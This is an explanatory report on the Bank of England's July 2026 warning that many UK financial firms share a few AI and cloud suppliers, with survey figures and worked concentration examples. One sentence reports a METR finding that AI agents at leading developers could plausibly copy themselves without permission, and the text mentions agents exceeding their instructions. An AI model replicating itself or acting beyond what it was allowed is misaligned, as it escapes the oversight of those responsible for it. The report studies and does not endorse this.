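# The Bank of England's July 2026 warning on AI and cloud provider concentration

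## Financial shocks, AI suppliers and the Bank of England's role

The Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, helps keep the country's financial system working when something goes wrong. In July 2026 it warned that many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers, now including developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, so trouble at one supplier could disrupt several firms at once. It gave the warning in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), or FSR, a twice-yearly assessment of risks to the system. Most of these suppliers are awkward for the Bank to address because they are not financial firms and its powers mostly concern banks.

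### Who does what

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) produces the FSR. It has twelve voting members: the Governor, four deputy governors, one of the Bank's executive directors, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and five people from outside. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) describes the FPC's task as finding and monitoring systemic risks, and acting to remove or reduce them. In UK law, a systemic risk is one that threatens the stability of the whole financial system or a significant part of it. A single bank's losses from its own bad lending are usually not the FPC's responsibility.

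The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, checks whether individual firms are safe and sound. It supervises around 1,500 firms, including banks and insurers, according to the Bank of England's *Financial stability* overview. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which is separate from the Bank, regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. It also supervises the soundness of many firms that the PRA does not supervise.

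The Treasury, the government's finance ministry, has a seat on the FPC but no vote. Each year it must tell the committee the government's economic policy and recommend how the committee should approach its work. Its November 2025 letter, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), places financial services at the centre of the government's growth plans and treats stability as the precondition for growth. The Treasury also decides which technology suppliers the financial regulators may oversee directly.

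The FPC can give the PRA and the FCA binding directions, but only over tools that Parliament has approved. As of September 2024, those tools covered bank capital, bank leverage and mortgage lending, but not technology suppliers. For most other matters, the committee makes recommendations. The PRA and the FCA must follow a recommendation or explain why they have not, while other bodies have no legal duty to reply. The committee can also express concern publicly. Bennett and colleagues think that a warning is sometimes enough to make firms act, but that the years before the 2008 financial crisis showed it is not always enough.

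### Shocks and amplifiers

The FPC defines a financial system as stable when it keeps supplying vital services to households and businesses, and absorbs shocks rather than amplifying them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024), a paper on how the system copes with operational failures, sorts those services into three groups: payments and settlement, moving money from savers to borrowers, and insurance and other ways of spreading risk. A system can meet this definition even if share prices fall or a bank fails, provided people can still make payments, borrow and buy insurance.

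A shock is the event that starts the trouble, while an amplifier is a feature of the system that makes the shock larger, faster or wider without having caused it. The two are easy to confuse during a crisis, but the UK government bond market in September 2022 is a fairly clear example of the difference.

The UK government borrows by selling bonds called gilts. When investors demand a higher interest rate on gilts, the price of existing ones falls. On 23 September 2022 the government announced a "mini-budget" of large tax cuts, and gilt prices dropped. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds amplified this shock. Pension schemes used these funds to match their assets to the pensions they owed, and the funds borrowed money to buy more gilts than their own capital would cover.

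*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives a worked example. A pension scheme with £100 puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. When gilt prices fall by 20%, the fund's gilts are worth £120, exactly what it owes, so its capital is gone. The scheme could rescue the fund with its remaining £70, but its trustees may have to approve the transfer and the fund's lenders will not wait. The fund therefore sells gilts to repay its debt, which pushes prices down further and puts the next fund in the same position.

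Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues record in *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (2023) that by 28 September the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days, three times the largest previous move over a similar period. On the FPC's recommendation, the Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts over the next two and a half weeks to stop the spiral of forced selling. To estimate how much of the fall in prices came from forced selling by LDI funds, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts of similar maturity that the funds held in different amounts. They attributed about half of the fall to forced selling and said the mini-budget likely accounted for the rest. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and the funds' share might have been higher without the Bank's purchases.

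None of this required AI, but two details bear on technology. The first is that custody banks, which hold assets on behalf of the funds, struggled to process the volume of requests. The Bank of England found that those with automated processes coped much better than those working by hand. This operational weakness made the financial crisis worse. A computer outage, which would be a shock in its own right in calm markets, could similarly amplify a crisis if it happened in a week like that one.

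Timing also matters, because when many firms do the same thing within a few days, the crowding itself does harm. In early 2026, around the outbreak of conflict in the Middle East, hedge funds sold roughly twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold in 2022 before the Bank of England intervened, yet the market kept working. The Bank attributes much of the difference to speed. The 2022 sales came within a single week, while those of 2026 were spread over a month and found willing buyers.

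When the FPC set out its approach in March 2024, no operational incident in the UK financial sector had yet led to financial instability. The case for concern about technology failures rests on smaller incidents and on reasoning about how a larger one might unfold.

### What sits beneath a bank's AI tool

A third-party provider is an outside company that supplies a service a financial firm relies on, such as computing, software, data or an AI model. Banks have long depended on such companies. AI lengthens the supply chain, because the company that sells a bank an AI tool has often bought the important parts of it from another company.

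Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, divide the AI industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt to their own products.) From inside a bank, a slightly different list is more useful:

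- the bank's own application, which its staff or customers use
- the software vendor, whose product does a particular job inside that application
- the model, which takes in data and returns a score, a piece of text or a decision
- the cloud, meaning computing power, storage and software that a cloud provider rents out over the internet
- the chips and data centres, along with the electricity, water and network links they need

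Fraud detection is one of the most common uses of AI in UK finance. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a paper on AI in the financial system, reports that 64% of firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA used AI for fraud detection or planned to. The example below, a fraud check on a payment, is invented, and some banks do more of the work on their own machines than the bank described here.

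A customer uses her bank's app to send £900 to an account she has never paid before. The bank's payment system holds the money and sends its fraud vendor the amount, the time, the phone she is using and her usual pattern of spending. The vendor's software adds any data it has on the receiving account and sends everything to a model, which the vendor may have built itself or may pay a model provider to use. Either way, the model runs on a cloud provider's servers, so the request first goes through the cloud's login and routing systems, which check the vendor's credentials and find a server with spare capacity. Chips in a data centre then run the model, which produces a number, say an 87% chance of fraud. The vendor's software converts this to "high risk" and sends that rating to the bank, whose own rule is to hold any high-risk payment and ring the customer.

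Whichever layer fails, the bank's staff get no score and have to choose between letting payments through unchecked and holding them all. They may not know which layer failed, because the bank's contract is with the vendor, and the model and cloud providers are the vendor's suppliers.

Two banks may use different fraud vendors, but if both vendors rent from the same cloud provider, one fault there can stop both banks' fraud checks. The banks then share a common dependency, which is a provider, model, software component or utility that several firms rely on at the same time, knowingly or not. The banks may not know this, because neither could find the overlap by reading its own contracts.

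### Why firms buy, and why they struggle to switch

Cost is the main reason a bank doesn't build all this itself. The BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists lower costs and the wish to stay competitive among the reasons financial firms adopt AI, and building a leading model would defeat the first of those. A developer spends a vast amount on a model before it has any customers, and can then spread that cost over everyone who uses it. No bank is going to match the investment in the infrastructure behind these models. Analysts now expect the five largest AI-focused technology companies to make over $1 trillion of capital investment in 2028 alone, according to figures the Bank of England cites.

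Building AI models in-house only partly reduces a bank's dependence on outside suppliers. The Bank of England notes that firms that develop their own models may still need a cloud provider to train and run them, and outside companies to supply the data. Buying can also be safer. A big cloud provider can offer security features and storage that a small insurer could not afford on its own, and the FPC accepts that outside services make some firms more resilient. Every firm may therefore be making a sensible choice when it buys, but the system may still end up relying on very few companies. No single firm has much reason to take that into account when deciding whether to buy.

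How much this matters depends on substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully a firm can replace a provider that fails or withdraws. Losing an anti-fraud vendor would do little harm to a bank that could switch to another in an hour. In practice, several obstacles make switching harder.

A bank may have few real alternatives to its current AI supplier. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has pointed to large technology companies that sell both AI models and the infrastructure to run them. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) treats this as a reason for closer monitoring, because one company then controls several things a customer needs. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026), a BIS bulletin, describes how many of the largest AI firms expand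 into more layers of that chain as they grow. A bank that drops one company's model could find that the replacement runs on the same company's cloud. However, the FSB also reports new entrants and cheaper open-weight models, whose learned parameters a firm can adapt itself, and these give banks other options.

Changing supplier is risky even when an alternative is available. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, transferred its customers' data to a new IT platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed immediately, and the problems affected every TSB branch and a significant share of its 5.2 million customers. TSB had planned its move, but a bank changing supplier during an outage would have far less time to prepare. If it were replacing an AI model, it would also have to retest, because the new model will score the same payments differently and the old cut-off for "high risk" may no longer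 make sense. Around half of the firms in the 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, which would probably make retesting harder.

If many firms have arranged to use the same backup supplier, it may also lack the capacity to serve them all at once.

In November 2023, criminals used ransomware, software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays, against ICBC Financial Services, an American broker that processes trades in US government bonds. The attack caused some disruption in the bond market, but traders had several other ways to deal, which the Bank of England credits with limiting the wider damage.

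### Two routes from one supplier to many firms

A shared supplier can stop working because of a technical fault, a cyber-attack, a precautionary shutdown or its withdrawal from the business. In the fraud example, none of the banks that depend on the score receive it. People notice within minutes and need to know how long the outage will last and what the banks can do by hand. The FPC has set a time limit for the most important payments, which the system should be able to complete by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe disruption.

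A shared supplier can also lead many firms to act alike while its systems are working normally. Suppose an update makes the fraud model flag payments to one small lender. Every bank that uses the model starts holding those payments, and the lender runs short of cash even though no system has failed. The same could happen with larger sums. The Bank of England describes banks misjudging the same credit risk because their models share a flaw. It also describes trading firms building up similar positions because they use the same few models or data sets, then selling together when prices turn. In 2022, similar borrowing alone was enough to make the LDI funds sell together.

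Outages are much easier to detect and study than similar behaviour among firms, because they have a start time, an end time and customers who complain. Few of the authorities that answered an FSB survey in early 2025 were collecting any data on whether AI makes firms' market decisions move together. A spare supplier is a good remedy for an outage, but it may do little about firms acting alike if its model was trained on much the same data.

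## What the Bank of England said in July 2026

The Bank of England's warning about shared technology suppliers is part of a larger warning about cyber-attacks. In July 2026 the Bank argued that the newest AI models had become good enough at finding software flaws to threaten financial stability, and that one way the damage could spread was through suppliers with many financial customers. Its remarks on these suppliers appear in the Financial Stability Report (FSR), in a chapter on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in a few later statements. The FSR has no chapter on cloud or AI concentration.

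The FPC met on 26 June. On 7 July the Bank published the FSR and its account of the meeting, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the Governor, presented the findings at a press conference the same day. On 9 July he wrote to the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the Bank. He and three other FPC members gave evidence to the committee in person on 14 July.

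### How strong the warning was

The Bank of England says progress in frontier AI since December 2025 has brought a "significant increase in the risks to financial stability" through cyber and operational weaknesses. This is about the firmest sentence in the FSR on the subject, and it does not mention suppliers. The Bank is more tentative about them, saying that if AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, there "could" be consequences for the whole system, including through "correlated exposures at shared suppliers". That is, firms that use the same supplier may be open to the same flaw, and an attacker who finds it once may be able to use it against all of them.

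Earlier in 2026, the FPC grouped the risks from AI in finance into four channels: the core decisions of banks and insurers, financial markets, operational problems at AI service providers, and external cyber threats. The July chapter is mostly about cyber threats. It also covers suppliers because security flaws are often in products that many firms buy.

The FPC also used the mildest of its powers, as the parts of the Record that deal with AI contain no direction to regulators and no formal recommendation. The committee said firms should act now to fix flaws faster and manage the risks from their suppliers. It endorsed a May statement by the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury that tells firms to keep track of the outside applications, software libraries and services in their networks. It also wanted the authorities to consider how much resilience to expect of smaller technology providers as well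 as the largest, and to get the UK's critical third parties regime working.

Bailey's (2026) opening remarks in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* were mostly about government debt, share prices, AI companies' borrowing and bank capital. He introduced frontier AI as "one final point" on AI. He said that attacks could become more frequent and that firms could cause disruption by hurrying to defend themselves. He did not mention how few providers there are.

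### Why better AI makes a shared supplier riskier

The Bank's argument starts with how quickly AI models have improved. METR, an independent research organisation, rates models by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks they can complete. In 2020 the best models could manage tasks of a few seconds. The Bank reports that by mid-2026 they could complete 16-hour tasks about half the time, and that METR had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for task length from seven months to about four. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a hard exercise in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

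Results like these date quickly. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Bailey says a model lasts two or three months before something more powerful replaces it.

Companies were already using the models to search their own products for flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that usually publishes fewer than five flaws a month, published 26 in May. Anthropic also used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search open-source software, and by 22 May it had found 23,019 possible flaws and reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers.

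This helps defenders, but the flaws still have to be fixed. A bank that hears of one must check that it is real, judge how serious it is and find out which of its systems contain it. The bank then has to repair the flaw, test the repair and install it without breaking anything else. If hundreds of flaws are reported together, staff may skip some testing, and a bad fix can take down a system that no attacker has touched. The FPC concluded that this work, known as patching, could itself become a source of systemic risk. A supplier's mistake is worse than a bank's because a faulty update can go to all of the supplier's customers.

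The Bank was fairly careful about the limits of the evidence. AISI's tests included no active defenders, so they did not show that a model could break into a well-defended bank undetected. METR had found in May 2026 that AI agents inside the leading developers could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission, but not robustly. The Bank advised assuming that such limits would not last, since the models had already overcome several that once looked important.

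### Three scenarios

The FPC thinks the outcome depends on how much further the models improve, how quickly attackers get hold of them and how quickly firms adapt. Since it could not predict any of these with confidence, it considered three scenarios. The Bank of England calls them "indicative" and does not say how likely each one is. In all of them, firms have to patch much more often and make more errors as a result.

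In the best case, AI gains few new attacking abilities in the near term, attackers are slow to obtain the ones that exist, and defenders adapt in time. Large firms, their main suppliers and important open-source projects fix flaws faster than attackers can use them at scale. The backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly level, although constant patching is a strain and takes money from other things.

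The Bank makes its clearest statement about AI developers as suppliers in the optimistic scenario. It says that if firms come to rely on "a handful of frontier AI providers" to find and fix flaws, this "could also represent a new channel of concentration risk". An optimistic scenario is an odd place for this warning, but the logic is sound, because firms will depend more on the few companies that make the models as the models get better at defence.

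The Bank does not say what would then go wrong. A provider might suspend its service, perhaps after being attacked, and many banks would simultaneously lose their main tool for finding flaws. Or the model might miss a certain kind of flaw, and every bank that relied on it would leave that kind unfixed. The banks would notice a suspension at once, but they might not discover the missed flaws until somebody exploited one.

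The middle case is the most relevant to shared suppliers. In it, the models improve but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own. Large firms, major suppliers and the authorities keep up, while others fall behind. The danger to the system then comes less from flaws accumulating inside the banks than from what many of them share. An attacker might break into a common provider, the provider might shut down its service as a precaution, or its customers might all struggle to patch and restart connected systems at the same time.

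In the middle case, the Bank names smaller shared suppliers, managed service providers (companies that run other firms' IT), common software components and sectors such as telecoms. Technology giants are less of a concern because the scenario assumes that the biggest companies adapt. The four cloud providers that came under the critical third parties regime the following week are therefore poor examples of the middle case. A better example would be a little-known software company that connects fifty insurers to the payment system.

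Smaller financial firms may be especially exposed to this. The Bank notes that they often have simpler systems, but may rely more on outside software and have fewer specialists to install suppliers' fixes.

In the worst case, the models rapidly become much better at attacking, and criminals or hostile states get them soon afterwards. The models might leak from a developer, or attackers might use open-weight models, which AISI's evidence suggests may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Firms adapt too slowly, so known but unfixed flaws accumulate in their own systems and in software used across the sector. Attackers can then exploit the same flaw at several firms and suppliers at once. Some firms install emergency fixes that haven't been properly tested. Suppliers cannot help all their customers at the same time, and the disruption could spread through payments, trading,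 clearing and settlement. If nobody can tell how bad the damage is, confidence in the wider system could suffer.

The closest this chapter comes to measuring likelihood is an opinion survey. In the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents to the Bank's Systemic Risk Survey put cyber-attack among their top five risks to the UK financial system, and 26% put it first. They answered before developers had announced the latest AI models. The survey shows that people in finance worry about cyber-attacks, but not how much of the danger comes from shared suppliers.

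### Whether shared providers make shocks spread faster

The Bank of England said that a problem at a shared supplier could affect several institutions at once. It attributed the extra speed of shocks to AI, because attackers with better models can find and use flaws sooner. The Bank did not quite say in its July chapters on AI that dependence on the same providers makes shocks spread faster, and neither did Bailey in his opening remarks or any of the witnesses at the hearing. The distinction between how far a shock reaches and how fast it spreads matters little during an outage, since a failure that stops twenty banks in the same minute is both wide and fast. But it matters for the remedy, because faster patching may help against quick attackers but does not reduce the number of banks that rely on one supplier.

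Outside the FSR, the letter of 9 July is the fullest statement on suppliers (Bailey, 2026). It repeats the point about correlated exposures in almost the same words, and adds that reliance on outside technology companies is "a longstanding feature of the financial system". Bailey says a firm can search its own systems thoroughly and still be at risk from a supplier's. He wants firms to plan for the possibility that an attacker has compromised a supplier's systems, and to be sure they can restore service if that happens. The Bank's tests, including the FPC's cyber stress tests, are likely to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once. He also says some providers may be important to several sectors and still fall below the threshold for direct oversight.

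Suppliers got much less attention at the hearing. According to the Treasury Committee's transcript, Bailey said the risks to financial stability had increased since January, mainly because of the conflict in the Middle East and frontier AI. When he was later asked about the dangers facing banks, he and his questioner named AI share prices, borrowing in the government bond and equity markets, and frontier AI, but did not list shared suppliers separately. Bobby Dean, an MP on the committee, asked whether regulators could see inside the technology companies' "black boxes". Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, replied that supervision was only just beginning and that the four companies had been open in earlier discussions. Dean asked whether the Bank had the expertise to hold them to account, and Benjamin pointed to the PRA's specialists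 in operational resilience.

Outside accounts vary in how closely they follow the Bank. AJ Bell's news report, *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, quotes the sentence on cyber and operational vulnerabilities. UK Finance, the trade body for banks, lists managed service providers, software components, telecoms, energy and frontier AI providers together as outside dependencies, and says that a compromise at a common provider could disrupt many firms. This reading is reasonable, but it merges two of the Bank's scenarios. The Bank raised dependence on frontier AI providers in its best-case scenario and described the compromise of a common provider in its middle one.

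### Similar behaviour in markets

The Bank of England ends its frontier AI chapter by discussing effects other than cyber-attacks. It calls these effects "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative". One is correlated behaviour in trading, where firms take similar actions at the same time.

The Bank's evidence suggested that trading firms mainly used the more autonomous AI systems for research, coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Few seemed ready to let a system trade by itself, partly because its outputs are hard to predict and firms cannot easily test it against changing markets. This could change if AI began to outperform older models in tests. Firms might then rely on it directly for trading or investment decisions, and markets might adjust to news at a different speed, with more firms trading in the same direction.

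Bailey told MPs that trading systems built from AI agents were "still more talk than actuality", partly because it was unclear who would be legally responsible for an agent that went beyond its instructions. He also asked them to consider frontier AI, by which he meant the cyber threat, separately from the risks of banks' own use of AI, and said the two were equally important.

In the July passage, the Bank says that AI systems may react to new information in similar ways. Unlike the example of trading firms in its 2025 paper on AI, this mechanism does not depend on firms sharing models, data or a provider. The Bank asks whether regulators could see such reactions happening and step in, and it is helping to build a simulated market, Project Logos, to study how such systems behave.

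### AI companies as investments

The FSR also warns, in a separate chapter, about the high share prices of AI companies and the amount they are borrowing. The two warnings are easy to confuse because they involve some of the same companies. The Bank's five "hyperscalers", the largest AI-focused technology companies, are Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Most of them also rent out cloud computing.

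The Bank of England uses the term "concentration risk" in two senses. In its chapter on frontier AI, the term means that many firms rely on a few providers. In its chapter on investment, it means that a few companies make up a large part of the stock market. AI companies account for about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from around a quarter in 2022. A pension fund can lose money when its Microsoft shares fall, even if it uses none of Microsoft's software. A failure of Microsoft's cloud can take down the payment system of any bank that runs it there, including banks that own no Microsoft shares.

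In the Bank of England's Record, the FPC judged that "shocks to AI-related assets could propagate more widely through the financial system". The assets in question are shares and debt, so this warning is not about an outage at a cloud provider. The committee cites AI companies' growing links with other sectors and their increasing need for outside finance. The five hyperscalers made up only 3% of outstanding investment-grade corporate debt in US dollars at the end of 2025, but had issued over 15% of the new debt by early May 2026.

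The Bank has also gone much further in measuring the investment risk. Its staff modelled a collapse in AI valuations in which US shares fall by 45% over six quarters and the extra interest companies pay on their bonds over safe government debt rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of that coming from more expensive credit and just over a third from the fall in shares. UK banks had already withstood stress tests that covered economic damage on this scale.

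Neither AI chapter has anything comparable for the failure of a shared provider. The Bank does not estimate the probability of such a failure or the loss it would cause, so readers cannot tell from the FSR whether it would be worse than a fall in AI shares. The tests Bailey described in his letter might eventually provide some figures.

The two risks could still occur together. If an AI developer ran out of money and withdrew its model, its lenders would take losses while its customers were looking for a replacement.

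### The assessment in November 2026

HM Treasury wrote to the FPC again on 28 October, before the next report. In the letter, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), it thanked the committee for its work on AI, "including on operational resilience and market stability", and welcomed the inclusion of these risks in the FPC's newly revised medium-term priorities.

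The Bank of England published its next FSR on 26 November. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) lists investors' repeated changes of mind about how much AI companies would earn among the main developments since July, along with the continuing conflict in the Middle East and growing concern about government debt. Borrowing by AI companies had also kept rising. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones news story, reports the Bank's estimate that the hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, or around 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies.

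In July the Bank's staff were also still studying how AI agents might be used in payments and trading. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the FPC's November assessment considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or deal with one another across institutions. The magazine says the Bank warned that this could amplify price swings and cash shortages. Agents could react alike even if each came from a different provider.

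## How concentrated the supply of AI and cloud services is

The July warning rested on the idea that many financial firms share a few technology suppliers. The best UK measurement of this came on 26 October, when the Bank and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. That share is high, but it is a share of relationships, so a bank's entire payment system may count the same as a chatbot that three employees are testing.

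### The October 2026 survey

Firms could choose whether to take part in the survey. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) linked to the questionnaire and gave a closing date of 31 July. Because the invitation was open, the number of invited firms is unclear and a response rate would not mean much. The technology news site DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, of which 105 completed the full survey, with its detailed questions about AI agents. The PRA alone supervises around 1,500 firms, so most of the sector did not answer, and those that did were probably more interested in AI than the rest. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

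Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. Materiality is a firm's own judgement of how much a system matters. In the previous survey, the regulators told firms to consider factors such as the number of customers affected, the money at stake and the system's importance to business decisions.

The 53% that got most of the headlines is the third-party share of highly material AI systems, which are a small group. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that firms rated only around 7% of their systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024. Multiplying the two shares shows that about 4% of all systems in the 2026 survey were both highly material and bought from outside, compared with nearly 6% in 2024. The number of highly material systems still rose,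 because growth in the total number of systems more than offset the fall in their share.

On a more worrying reading of the same numbers, firms seem to have become more willing to buy the systems that matter most to them. In 2026 they were about 1.8 times as likely to give the top rating to a third-party system as to one of their own, whereas in 2024 there was hardly any difference.

All these percentages are shares of systems, so the biggest users of AI influence them most. Wraight notes that ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, while almost half of respondents had ten or fewer. If those ten firms, with their large technology departments, bought only a quarter of their systems, the others would have to buy about half of theirs to produce the 39% average. Smaller firms could therefore depend on suppliers much more than the average suggests, though it is also consistent with them depending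 on suppliers less.

### What firms know about the systems they buy

Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. According to Wraight, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. About half said overseeing third-party systems was a governance difficulty, and 34% called limited transparency a major constraint on buying AI.

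The FCA spoke to around 140 firms during 2025 and similarly concluded that they found it a "challenge" to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fitted their own risk rules, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

This ignorance also limits the reliability of the survey's 79% figure, which depends on how well respondents know their own supply chains. Of the respondents, 40% rate dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years.

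People still make most of the decisions that involve AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a task in several steps. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms in the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to help staff make decisions. In 46% of firms, agents could take actions within fixed rules, and in 22% they could act with some independence but needed human approval for certain steps. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents for trades, payments or decisions about customers within the next year.

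If a supplier of AI agents failed, most firms would lose a tool that helps staff do their work. Other kinds of AI already do more on their own, such as a fraud model that holds up a payment automatically. In the 2024 survey, 55% of all AI uses involved some automated decision-making.

### Comparing 2026 with 2024

The share of AI systems supplied by third parties rose from 17% in the 2022 survey to 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. The upward trend is probably real, but the size of the latest rise is doubtful. The regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparisons.

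The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had 118 respondents, 68 of them banks. It counted "use cases", the particular jobs a firm gives to AI, while press accounts of the 2026 survey count "systems". One system can do several jobs, so a firm could report different totals under the two terms even if its use of AI had not changed.

AI use has also shifted towards operations and IT, which grew from around 22% of uses in 2024 to around 31% in 2026. Third parties supplied 56% of the uses in that area in 2024, while their share across all the other areas together works out at about 27%. If every area had kept its 2024 third-party share, this shift alone would have raised the overall share from 33% to about 36%. It could therefore account for a little under half of the actual rise.

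The figures for the largest providers are even harder to compare. In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The three most frequently named providers in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. The 2026 figure of 79% is a share of relationships, and it covers cloud and computing together. The rise from 73% to 79% could reflect more concentration, a wider category or a different set of firms.

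Even within one survey, the share of mentions is a poor measure of how dependent each firm is. If 100 banks each name three cloud providers, and 73 banks name each of the three largest, those three receive 219 of the 300 mentions, or 73%, and every bank has more than one provider. If each bank instead uses a single provider, and 73 of them use one of the three largest, the share is still 73%, but no bank has a second provider.

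The biggest change in the series is in models, where the Bank of England puts the top three providers' share at 18% in 2022 and 44% in 2024. Some of this rise is probably due to the arrival of a new product, because the 2022 survey came before ChatGPT, when a "model provider" was more likely to be a specialist in something like credit scoring or fraud. Even in 2024, the most common type of AI in UK finance was gradient boosting, with 32% of use cases, compared with 17% for foundation models. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, and a bank's own data scientists can build it on fairly ordinary computers. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. Firms have moved from AI they can often build themselves towards AI they mostly have to get from other companies.

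### The Cambridge survey

For its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, asked financial firms, technology vendors and regulators around the world which suppliers they used. Among financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the firms, and the largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), served 46%.

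These are shares of firms, and a firm can appear in several of them. At least a third of the firms must use both OpenAI and Google, since 76% and 57% add up to 133%. If a bank runs its credit decisions on Google's model and a few of its lawyers try OpenAI's, it counts once for each provider. OpenAI's figure does not mean that it handles three quarters of the AI work in finance.

The survey is also global, so the UK could look different. According to CCAF, 63% of financial firms had internal workflows built on external foundation models. A bank may well describe an assistant it builds for its staff as in-house, even though another company's model generates every answer.

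That probably applies to many systems in the UK survey. If 56% of the reported systems were generative and 39% came from third parties, then at least 17% were generative systems that firms did not count as third-party. Some of these may use models that firms downloaded and run on their own machines, and a few firms may have trained their own. The rest depend on an outside model provider but are not counted in the 39%.

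### The AI Consortium's workshop

The Bank and the FCA also run the AI Consortium, where people from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities discuss AI in finance in a personal capacity. One of its workshops studied concentration. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February describe firms that cannot tell how a vendor's model works or when it will next change. Vendors often update their products at short notice. Members saw this as a possible source of correlated risk.

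By June the workshop had carried out a small survey. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the June meeting say the results pointed to concentration "particularly at the model and compute levels", with few alternatives. The members thought this mattered most where AI supports what regulators call important business services, whose disruption could threaten a firm's soundness or financial stability. They also worried about a shortage of people with the right skills, which may leave a firm unable to install a second model even when one is available. Provider shares do not measure this kind of concentration.

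This is weaker evidence than either of the larger surveys. The workshop leads questioned people in their professional network, and the minutes give neither the number of replies nor any percentages. One member of the consortium pointed out that firms define an AI use case differently, which is a problem for any survey that counts them. As of June, the consortium planned to publish its workshops' conclusions later in the year.

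Its members do agree with the surveys that concentration seems greatest in the layers furthest from the bank, which are also the ones the bank knows least about.

### Ten banks and six vendors

Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) notes that different software vendors may use the same model or cloud. This can hide how concentrated the supply is.

Suppose ten banks each buy a fraud-detection tool from one of six competing software vendors, which have no owners in common. Each vendor pays to use one of two models, X or Y. The developers of X and Y are rivals too, but both run their models on the same cloud, Z.

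| Software vendor | Banks that buy from it | Model | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | X | Z |
| B | 4, 5 | Y | Z |
| C | 6, 7 | X | Z |
| D | 8 | Y | Z |
| E | 9 | X | Z |
| F | 10 | Y | Z |

A regulator who collected the banks' contracts would see only the first two columns. The largest vendor supplies three of the ten banks, so the market looks reasonably competitive. The third column is more concentrated, with six banks depending on model X and four on model Y, and in the last column all ten depend on one company.

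Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's market share and adds up the results. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. For the vendors the index is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.20, equivalent to five equal suppliers. For the models it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, equivalent to about 1.9, and for the cloud it is 1, equivalent to a single supplier. The measured concentration of the same ten purchases therefore depends on the layer.

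Suppose bank 1 signs a backup contract with vendor D. The contract would help if vendor A went bankrupt or model X stopped working, because D uses model Y, but it would not help if cloud Z failed. To find out that both vendors depend on cloud Z, bank 1 would have to ask them, and they would have to ask their model providers.

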